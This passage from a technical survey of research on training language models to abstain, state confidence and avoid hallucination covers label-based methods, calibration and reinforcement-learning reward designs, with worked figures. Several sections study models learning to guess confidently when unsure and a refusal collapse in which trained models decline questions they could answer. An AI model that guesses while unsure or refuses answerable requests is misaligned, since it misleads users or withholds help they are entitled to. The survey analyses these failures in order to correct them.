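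The first version learned the correct answer to every training question. On new questions, it gave more wrong answers the less familiar the questions were. The second learned to say "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, and it declined new questions more often the less familiar they were. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions without regard to familiarity. Its replies did not vary with familiarity the way the second version's did.

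Since the versions differed only in their labels, the experiment shows that the labels caused the difference in behavior. It supports both halves of Schulman's hypothesis. The first version learned to assert answers it did not have. The third learned to say "I don't know" regardless of what it knew, so it also withheld answers it had.

A test with multiple-choice questions suggests how this happens. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same split. If a model can't work out the right answer to a training question, it can still reduce its training error by predicting the kind of answer that such questions usually have. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess".

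In reinforcement learning, the reward determines which response scores best when the model doesn't know the answer. The researchers gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 points on average (2 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.75). The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when the penalty for abstaining was also 3 points, but abstained when there was no such penalty. The penalty for errors was the same in both cases, so it discourages guessing only if abstaining loses fewer points than guessing does on average.

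Reward models, which score answers in place of an answer key, showed the same pattern. A reward model trained only on correct answers to unfamiliar questions gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including false ones. This matters for long answers, where checking every claim during training is slow and expensive. Kang and colleagues therefore trained one reward model on Llama 2 7B's own answers, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects, and another on answers from GPT-3.5, which has more knowledge. When they used these reward models to train Llama to write biographies, 64% of its claims were true with the first and 53% with the second.

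### The hallucination tax

If right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, training on them should make a model refuse less often. AbstentionBench could not isolate this effect because the models it compared differed in several aspects of their training. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, compared the same models before and after a single stage of training. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0.

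After training, every model refused fewer unanswerable questions, even though each prompt instructed it to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The relative drop was large, but the models had not been good at refusing even before training.

The researchers then used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to make some of the training problems unanswerable. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. With the words "starting with 1" removed, many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. A model also trained on unanswerable problems, where only a refusal earned the point, replied that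 it did not know.

The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that three of the models refused after ordinary training and after training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable.

| Model | Mathematics, ordinary | Mathematics, with 10% | Factual, ordinary | Factual, with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 |

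The fourth and smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused only 4% of the mathematics problems with the 10% mixture. It learned to refuse when the share was 30%.

Shi and colleagues conclude from the factual results that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. That goes further than the evidence. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions might also refuse many factual questions it could answer, and they did not test for this, since all their answerable test questions were mathematical or scientific.

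Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by up to 5 percentage points, and by as much as 10 on one small set. One reason is that the reward can favor refusing when a model can't tell which problems are unanswerable. If 10% are unanswerable, refusing earns 0.1 points on average, while attempting a problem earns 0.9 times the chance of solving it when it is answerable, so refusing is better when that chance is below 11%. If half are unanswerable, refusing is better unless the model is certain to solve the answerable ones. In the experiment, Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from 36% with no unanswerable problems in the training set to 25% when they made up half of it.

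Faulty examples may have added to the losses. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered, about 13% failed. If some of these were still solvable, the model could earn a point on them only by refusing a question that had an answer, which is the kind of example Schulman warned about.

### Sorting the training questions

The experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests a remedy that needs no reinforcement learning, which is to attach "I don't know" to the questions that a model can't answer. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this in four steps:

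1. Ask the model each question in a training set.
2. Compare its answer with the reference answer, and label the question known or unknown.
3. Keep the correct answer for the known questions and replace it with "I don't know" for the unknown ones.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.

Later methods changed individual steps. Some sample several answers from the model or measure how much the answers disagree, which can remove the need for reference answers. Others train the model to prefer one reply over another, add a special "rejection" token to its vocabulary, or have it mark its answer as "sure" or "unsure".

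Gekhman and colleagues tried the basic recipe on their half-and-half mixture. At the best stopping point, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model attempted only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%. With the new labels, accuracy also no longer declined with longer training.

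The labels in step 2 are the weak point. Suppose a model has a 37.5% chance of answering a question correctly. If the method samples only one answer, it has a 37.5% chance of labeling the question as known, and two runs would disagree about the label 47% of the time (2 × 0.375 × 0.625).

Of 1,000 such questions, about 375 would teach the model to answer and 625 would teach it to decline. If nothing in the model's internal states separates the two groups, training pushes it to decline 62.5% of similar questions at random. It would then answer about 14% of them correctly and 23% wrongly, and it would be no more likely to be right on the questions it answers than on the ones it declines.

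Drawing more answers makes the label stable but not necessarily right. A majority rule would label this question unknown every time, while a rule that requires one success in eight would usually label it known. Which label is better depends on the error penalty, since answering at a 37.5% chance is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.6. A label of "known" or "unknown" therefore depends on a judgment, usually unstated, about how bad errors are.

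*Purging the Gray Zone* avoids the decision by leaving such questions out of the training set. The method, called GeoDe, trains a linear probe on 10,000 questions to predict from the model's internal state whether it will answer correctly. The probe's boundary divides the states into two sides, and the distance from the boundary is

distance = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖

where x is the internal state and w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. GeoDe keeps the 25% of the remaining questions that lie farthest from the boundary and trains the model to answer those on one side and decline those on the other. A question with 3 correct answers in 8 would probably lie near the boundary and drop out. In the tenth of questions closest to it, the probe separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC below 0.6.

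The study's main score combines two F-scores, one for answering known questions correctly and one for declining unknown ones. On trivia questions, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0 with R-Tuning and 77.6 with GeoDe. Training on the 25% of questions nearest the boundary gave 73.2, which supports the idea that these ambiguous questions do harm.

It is less clear that finding them requires a probe. A stricter version of R-Tuning, which draws ten answers and keeps only questions with all ten right or all ten wrong, scored 76.2. This was below GeoDe's score when the probe read the model's state at the end of the question, but above its score of 75.6 when the probe read the state after the answer. The evaluation also has the labelling problem that the method tries to remove, because it sorts the test questions by whether the original model answered them correctly.

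Better labels did not end unnecessary refusals. In one test the researchers gave the model a passage that contained the answer. Before training, it answered 71.2% of the questions correctly and 28.8% wrongly. After training with the probe that read the state following the answer, it answered 55.8% correctly and 9.2% wrongly. Wrong answers therefore fell by about 20 percentage points, and correct answers by about 15. When the researchers varied the ratio of answers to refusals in a training set of fixed size, accuracy and hallucination rose together. This ratio thus affects how willing a model is to answer, as it did in the mathematics experiment.

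The study used models of up to 8 billion parameters and did not test long answers. Step 2 does not work as written for long answers. A biography may contain ten facts that the model knows and five that it does not, so neither keeping nor refusing the whole answer is right. One alternative is to train on long answers that the model generated itself, as the FLAME method does.

### Teaching a model to state its confidence

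A model that reports its confidence can give an intermediate value for a question it answers correctly in 3 of 8 attempts, rather than treating the answer as either known or unknown. Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to report such values, after finding that it claimed near-maximum confidence in almost every answer. He preregistered his method and criteria for success before collecting the evaluation data.

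Gemma answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli took its most frequent answer to each question and gave it a target confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He calls this number self-consistency, but it depends on an answer key, so a wrong answer repeated all ten times gets a target of 5%.

As planned, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions for which the most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training on false answers. Training lowered the AUROC of the model's stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509 and the model's accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with a low target confidence, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95% confidence.

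Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions. He had not planned this change, so he reports it as exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 he obtained from first-token probabilities. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets reached only 0.501, so practice with the format does not explain the gain.

However, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% when it stated 95%, so the numbers separate better answers from worse ones, but a user who took them literally would be badly misled. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. It had fallen by as much when the model trained only on correct answers, so the false answers in the second training set probably did not cause the drop.

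The model had few examples of intermediate values to learn from. Of the 2,000 training questions, it got 48% right in all ten samples, 36% wrong in all ten, and only 15% right in some samples and wrong in others. Cacioli suggests testing a larger model next, since its distribution may be smoother. His result comes from one small model and a single training run.

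## Reward experiments on short answers

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to label training questions as known or unknown in advance, because the reward applies to the model's own answers. Whether the model learns to decline depends on how the reward for "I don't know" compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others that the model gave to the same question. Suppose a model answers the Boardwalk question eight times, with "Oasis" twice and "The Stone Roses" six times. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

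advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each "Oasis" has an advantage of +1.73 and each "The Stone Roses" has −0.58. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. A rule called clipping limits how much one update can gain by changing an answer's probability. Most versions also subtract a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy, usually the model before training.

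If all eight answers earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the group, whether the answers are all correct, all wrong or all refusals.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single correct answer among eight has an advantage of +2.65. If seven of the eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of only +0.38.

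### Rewards for correctness alone

Training a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else can improve its recall of facts it stored in pretraining. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models this way and told them to answer without reasoning first. They removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models could not have learned the tested facts from the rewards. The table shows accuracy (%) before and after training.

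| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.2 → 46.4 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 |
| TriviaQA | 63.5 → 69.9 | 54.9 → 65.9 | 49.4 → 59.9 |
| PopQA | 23.5 → 31.4 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 17.0 → 22.3 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 → 4.7 | 3.6 → 4.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points on average on the first three sets. Larger models also improved, with Qwen2.5-72B going from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions. Training made almost no difference on SimpleQA, where the models began with about 4% of answers right. Most groups would therefore have contained only wrong answers, which earn identical rewards.

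Some of the measured gain may come from wording. Another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers, and the researchers compared 200 of its verdicts with human ones. Every disagreement was over an answer that the humans accepted and the model rejected. Agreement rose from 89% before training to 95% after, which suggests that the trained models phrased their answers in ways the judge recognised more easily. If this small sample is typical, better phrasing accounts for about 6 points of the apparent improvement.

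Yang and colleagues asked each original model every test question 128 times to find out which facts the trained models had recovered. Among the questions that the original model's greedy answer got wrong, the trained model answered about 52% correctly when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and 6% to 13% when it had not appeared at all. The trained models needed only one or two attempts to match what the original models achieved in 16 or 32, but the gap was much smaller by 256 attempts. Training therefore seems to make stored facts easier to reach rather than add new ones.

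The most useful training questions were ones the model seemed unable to answer. Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on these alone produced 83% of the full improvement. Training on an equal number of questions that the model usually got right produced 31%. A correct answer with a 0.5% chance of appearing in each sample has a 53% chance of never appearing in 128, so many of these answers can still appear during training. When one does, it is usually the only correct answer in its group, and GRPO gives it a large advantage. Questions that the model usually gets right mostly produce groups with identical rewards.

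The advantage of reinforcement learning over ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers varied with the kind of question. On Natural Questions, fine-tuning was much less effective and brought Qwen2.5-7B to only 23.7%. But on PopQA it achieved 73% to 96% of the improvement from reinforcement learning, depending on the model.

Yang and colleagues measured recall but not abstention. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, measured both and found that the same reward eliminates abstention. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B's correct answers rose from 38.7% to 56.3% while its abstention rate fell from 6% to zero. It also gave fewer wrong answers, because it had seldom abstained before training. Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate fell from 32.5% to zero. Its correct answers rose from 23% to 37%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 44.5% to 63%.

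The advantage formula explains the loss of refusals, because it can make refusing less likely but never more likely. If a group contains only errors and refusals, all rewards are 0, so the model doesn't change. If the group also contains a correct answer, a refusal gets the same negative advantage as an error.

### A separate reward for declining

Refusals must receive a higher reward than errors to survive training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a ternary reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With this error penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above one half. A refusal now has a positive advantage in a group where all the other answers are wrong.

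The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Their best-known result is for Llama with retrieved documents, where wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%. The next table shows results without documents, so they depend on the model's own knowledge. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over the four sets.

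| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Qwen: correct | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 9.8 | 11.3 |
| Correctness only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 28.6 | 70.6 |
| Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 |

The ternary reward reduced Llama's wrong answers by 33 percentage points and its correct answers by only 1 point. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 38% to 60%. R-Tuning, which trains on "I don't know" labels, reduced Llama's correct answers by 12 points and left it with more errors.

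The loss of correct answers looks larger when compared with the models trained for correctness alone, because training on the same questions can improve recall. By that comparison, the ternary reward lowered correct answers by 6 points in Llama and 10 in Qwen. For most purposes this would still be a good trade, since it also lowered wrong answers by 43 and 58 points.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, using the version with documents. They conclude that 0 works best, but their test favours that value. Their "truthfulness" score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which equals the average ternary reward when abstentions are worth 0. The model trained with 0 scored 37.2 and abstained on 24.0% of the questions, while the model trained with +0.5 scored 34.7 and abstained on 33.7%. If the test also gave half a point for each abstention,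 the +0.5 model would lead by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward for abstaining therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user.

### Tying the reward to the knowledge boundary

A fixed reward gives a refusal the same score whether or not the model could have answered. Wei and colleagues tried to correct this by asking the original model each training question 256 times. If it never gave the right answer, they rewarded abstaining on that question with +1. This made the ternary version slightly worse, lowering average truthfulness from 25.6 to 23.2 in the setting with documents. They suspect the labels for what the model could answer went out of date as it improved. Yang and colleagues' results support this explanation, because they show that training can bring out facts that never appear in the original model's samples.

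Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, avoids outdated labels by judging each question from the group of answers that GRPO already uses. If the group contains a correct answer, correct answers get a reward of +1, while errors and refusals get −1. If the group contains no correct answer, refusals get +1 and errors get −1.

They also divide training into two stages because they found that a fixed ternary reward could make a model refuse too much before its recall improved. Early in training, the most common type of group with refusals contained only refusals and errors, and every such group makes refusing more likely. With a batch size of 64, the model soon refused everything. All its groups then had identical rewards, so it stopped learning.

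In KARL's first stage, half of the questions use the plain correctness reward. For those questions, groups without a correct answer have no effect on training. The other half use KARL's reward, which keeps the model refusing some of the time. The second stage uses KARL's reward for every question. The table shows the results on Natural Questions as percentages of all questions.

| Training | Llama: correct | Declined | Wrong | Qwen: correct | Declined | Wrong |
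|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| Fixed ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

Gao and colleagues describe this as reducing hallucination without sacrificing accuracy, which is true compared with the original models. But without the second stage, Llama got 50.6% right and 31.4% wrong, so the second stage cut wrong answers by about 15 points and correct answers by 8.

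Whether KARL beats the fixed reward also depends on the error penalty. With a penalty of 1, Llama scores 26.0 with KARL and 23.4 with the fixed reward, but Qwen scores 2.1 with KARL and 6.8 with the fixed reward. Qwen abstains 83% of the time, but it gains more points from the errors it avoids than it loses from the answers it withholds. Gao and colleagues prefer a reliability score, which equals accuracy for a model that never abstains and 0 for one that always does. On that score, KARL beats the fixed reward for both models.

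Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, use a similar rule with groups of 16 answers. A question is within the boundary if at least one answer in the group is verified as correct, and beyond it otherwise. Within the boundary, the abstention reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Beyond it, a refusal earns +1 and a wrong answer 0. REIN adds the abstention reward to a correctness reward with twice the weight (8 against 4).

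Suppose a group of eight responses contains one "Oasis", five "The Stone Roses" and two refusals. The table compares the fixed ternary reward with REIN's two rewards combined, assuming a correctness reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It leaves out REIN's rewards for format and for reflecting on a draft answer.

| Answer | Count | Ternary reward | Advantage | REIN reward | Advantage |
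|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oasis" | 1 | +1 | +2.12 | +12 | +2.47 |
| "The Stone Roses" | 5 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.11 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | +0.71 | −4 | −0.96 |

Both rules make "Oasis" more likely. The ternary reward also makes refusals more likely, while REIN discourages them even more than wrong answers. Discouraging refusals makes sense if training can turn an occasional correct answer into a reliable one. One correct answer in eight is the same rate as 16 in 128, and Yang and colleagues found that training made about half of the facts in that range the model's first answer. For the other half, REIN discourages a refusal that would have avoided an error.

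If the single "Oasis" were another "The Stone Roses", both rules would give refusals an advantage of +1.73 and errors −0.58, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. KARL's reward would give the same numbers, which is why KARL needs its first stage. When Gao and colleagues used KARL's reward from the start, Llama got 36% of the questions right and declined 50%, much the same as with the fixed ternary reward. When they used only the correctness reward in the first stage, the model stopped refusing. The second stage then had no refusals to reward, and the model never learned to decline again.

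The boundary also depends on group size. A question the model answers correctly 5% of the time falls within the boundary in 56% of groups of 16, but in only 34% of groups of 8. One success in 16 is also a very lenient standard of knowledge for a user who wants an answer only if it is more likely right than wrong.

The results for REIN are limited evidence about factual recall, because Huang and colleagues used it to train on school mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and common sense. REIN checks only the final answer, whereas KnowRL, another reward method, also checks claims in the reasoning. On the mathematics set GSM8K, adding the abstention reward to ordinary GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on attempted questions from 84.8% to 90.2%, but the share of all questions it answered correctly hardly changed, from 84.6% to 84.3%.

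The researchers then checked the full method's refusals by drawing 64 more answers to each question. For 83% of the GSM8K questions the model refused, none of the 64 answers was correct. The model refused 71% of the questions that had no correct answer among the 64. REIN's "hallucination proxy" counts how often the model judges a wrong draft answer to be reliable, so it differs from the error rates above.

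### How refusals can spread to every question

Che and colleagues explain mathematically how a model can end up refusing questions it could answer. Let p be the probability that the model attempts a question and q the probability that its answer would be right. Training adjusts the log-odds of attempting it, v = ln(p/(1 − p)), which start at v₀. With an error penalty of λ, the average push on v is

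p(1 − p) × [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

Inside the square brackets, (1 + λ)q − λ is the expected score for answering. The last term comes from the KL penalty and pulls the model back towards the original. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both. It is 0.25 when the model attempts the question half the time, about 0.01 when p is 1%, and about 0.0001 when p is 0.01%. So as the model refuses more often, the effects of the reward and the KL penalty both shrink.

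The reward fades because a model that nearly always refuses almost never produces an answer that could earn a point. The KL penalty fades because it is an average over the trained model's own outputs, which are nearly all refusals. The total penalty for refusing is also limited. If the original model attempted a question 88% of the time, always refusing it gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β at 0.01, a typical value, the penalty is only 0.02 points.

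This doesn't explain why a model would start refusing questions it can answer, since the expected score pushes v up for those questions. Che and colleagues show that if each question had its own v, the model would end up close to the correct threshold. But in their analysis, all questions share the same few parameters, and the model's confidence signal has a limited range. When answering everything loses points on average, the hard questions push v down for the easy ones too. The easy questions can then reach the region where p(1 − p) is almost zero before their own rewards have much effect.

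A developer may not notice this from the training curve. The average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero as the model refuses more, which looks like progress.

GRPO can also distort training by changing the threshold for answering. Suppose refusals are so common that a group of eight contains one answer and seven refusals. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5, because the penalty also determines the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. Training therefore favours answering whenever q is above one half. With a penalty of 4.5 the threshold should be 0.82, so the model is trained to answer a question it has a 60% chance of getting right when it should refuse. When answers are more common within each group, the penalty regains its influence and training favours refusing such questions. The two effects balance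 when the model attempts these questions at a rate of roughly one divided by the group size, so the group size, rather than the penalty, determines how often it abstains on them.

Che and colleagues used trivia questions to look for the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They mixed questions the model usually got right with ones it usually got wrong, so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token had to mean either "answer" or "refuse". They trained the whole model with a method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion could not have caused the result.

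In all three runs, the median probability of answering on 500 new questions of the easier kind fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was no higher than 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In matching runs, they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that this signal had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

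Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed within ten steps and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more. It recovered between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still withheld many answers. This was a single run, and a developer with an ordinary training budget might have stopped long before the recovery.

The theorem assumes that separate parameters control the content of answers and the content of refusals, and that one adjustable number shifts the tendency to answer on every question. Neither assumption holds for a standard transformer, so the experiments are evidence that the collapse can happen in real language models, but not that the theorem predicts when it will. Che and colleagues also used a forced choice at the first token and did not test refusals in free text. The collapse that Gao and colleagues saw at a batch size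 of 64 suggests that the problem is not limited to forced-choice designs.

TruthRL, by contrast, reduced errors without driving the model to refuse everything. Che and colleagues note that its penalty for a wrong answer is 1, so the correct confidence threshold for answering is already one half and GRPO's distortion changes nothing. They add that selecting training questions or retrieving documents may make answering earn more reward on average than refusing, which would prevent the collapse. With documents, Llama originally got 48.8% of CRAG right and 43.5% wrong, so answering earned slightly more than refusing.

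This explanation fits TruthRL's results without documents less well. Before training, Qwen got 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong, so answering lost points. Yet after training it still attempted about a third of the questions and got 24.9% right. If the training questions were similar to the test questions, losing points by answering is not enough to cause a complete collapse.

### Always answering and stating a confidence

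One way to prevent refusals from spreading is to remove them from training, have the model state a confidence with every answer, and let the developer set the threshold. Under the Brier score, the average push on the stated confidence c is 2(q − c), where q is the probability that the answer is correct, and this push doesn't shrink as confidence falls. Che and colleagues tested this approach on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the share of questions with confidence above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. However, they used a probe to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the test does not show that the model could state it in words.

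Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model to state its confidence as a number. Their reward, with Y = 1 for a correct answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one, is

Y − (c − Y)²

A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence loses 0.81. Like the combined reward that Che and colleagues use, this reward favours the most likely answer and an honest confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this works with any scoring rule whose penalties are limited, provided that correctness has enough weight. It fails with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit. With that score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could do better by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence, which earns 0.

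When a model reports zero confidence, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong one, so a model that always reports zero gets no more reward for being right. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier score, and they gave it twice the weight in their own test.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each prompt included eight paragraphs, but they had removed one or both of the relevant ones from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had incomplete evidence. The table compares results on HotpotQA with averages over six other test sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

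| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

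The model trained only for correctness seems to have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. It was wrong on 37% of HotpotQA questions, and its calibration error was also 0.37, as it would be for a model that always stated 100%. Adding the confidence reward cut that error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. The model trained with this reward also did better than a separate classifier of the same size trained to predict which answers were right.

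The reward improved calibration more than the prompt did. When the researchers asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the confidence reward had an error of 0.09 without this analysis, and its responses were less than half as long. A developer can also use the stated confidence to combine several answers to the same question. Weighting each answer by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a majority vote.

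These results are only indirect evidence about parametric knowledge, because HotpotQA supplies its evidence in the prompt and the six other sets mix factual recall with mathematics, science and common sense. The calibration error of 0.21 on those six sets is still large. On unfamiliar material, the model also gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, totaling more than 100%.

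The model is also still limited in how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC on the other sets was 0.68. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a slightly higher AUROC, and it had to discard about half of its correct answers to make few errors. A developer who set a strict threshold on this model's stated confidence should therefore expect to withhold many correct answers.

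## Reward experiments on long answers

For a short question, a reward only has to rank a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. A long answer, such as a history of Oasis, can get 15 facts right, get 5 wrong and omit 30 others, so its reward must also assign a value to each extra claim.

### Why a precision reward shortens answers

The simplest choice is to reward precision. Suppose an answer has S supported claims out of T, and the model adds one more that has probability q of being right. The expected change in precision is

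(S + q)/(T + 1) − S/T = (q − S/T)/(T + 1)

which is positive only if q exceeds the answer's current precision. With 15 of 20 claims supported, a claim with a 70% chance of being right lowers the reward. Dropping weak claims raises precision, which also raises the bar for the claims that remain. At a precision of 0.95, even a claim with a 90% chance of being right lowers the reward, so the best answer contains only the model's safest claim. An error penalty does not have this effect, because its threshold of λ/(1 + λ) stays the same however good the rest of the answer is.

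An all-or-nothing reward, which pays 1 only if every claim has support, pushes harder in the same direction. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models with such a reward. The table gives the average number of claims per answer for one of them, Qwen3-4B, calculated from the published claim counts and accuracies. FActScore questions ask for biographies, and LongFact questions cover a range of topics. In the last column, the model also summarised its reasoning for the checker.

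| Claims per answer | Original | Trained | Trained, with reasoning summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore: supported | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| FActScore: unsupported | 11.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| LongFact: supported | 20.3 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| LongFact: unsupported | 2.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On LongFact, where the model was already right about 90% of the time, training removed about two unsupported claims per answer, but also six to ten supported ones. The ratio was much better on biographies, where most of the original claims were wrong.

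The share of biographies without any unsupported claim rose from 5% to 44%, but a refusal counts as a success on this measure, and the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. Refusals may depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when the model had no answer. Without this instruction in the test prompts, the model never refused an unanswerable question.

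The reward already deducted up to 0.2 for answers with too little detail. That was too small to change the incentive, since adding detail that earned back 0.1 was worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a fully supported answer by less than 10 percentage points. The researchers then tried two other corrections. A bonus for giving a more informative answer than the original model barely increased the number of claims. They suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judging model rated the short ones higher. A score for the number of claims lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

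Training for factuality does not always shorten answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the reward S/(T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Precision rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. They added the 1 only to avoid dividing by zero, but it also penalises very short answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores 0.5, while one with 30 claims, all correct, scores 0.97. Supported claims may also have risen because earlier fine-tuning had cut them to 17.5 per answer before the reward training began, which left room to recover.

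Training made the answers less relevant. A judging model rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's only 43.5% of the time. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

### Confidence in place of a fact-checker

Checking long answers takes a lot of work. Professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes for one biography, and automatic checkers have to search for evidence on every claim. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried using the model's own confidence as a signal that takes less work to obtain.

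They had GPT-3.5 split each answer into atomic claims and turn each claim into a question. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" becomes "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" They then drew 20 answers to each question from Llama 1 7B, grouped matching answers, and scored the claim by the share of answers in the largest group. The wording of the question matters because, if it were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model might split its answers between the cello and basketball, which would lower the score even though the model knows the instrument.

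The researchers gave each long answer a truthfulness score by averaging over all its claims. They then paired answers to the same prompt and trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so it needs no scoring during training.

The table shows the effect on biographies, in claims per answer. The comparison method took its scores from Wikipedia instead of the model's confidence.

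| Scores used in training | Llama 1: correct | Llama 1: wrong | Llama 2: correct | Llama 2: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Model's confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
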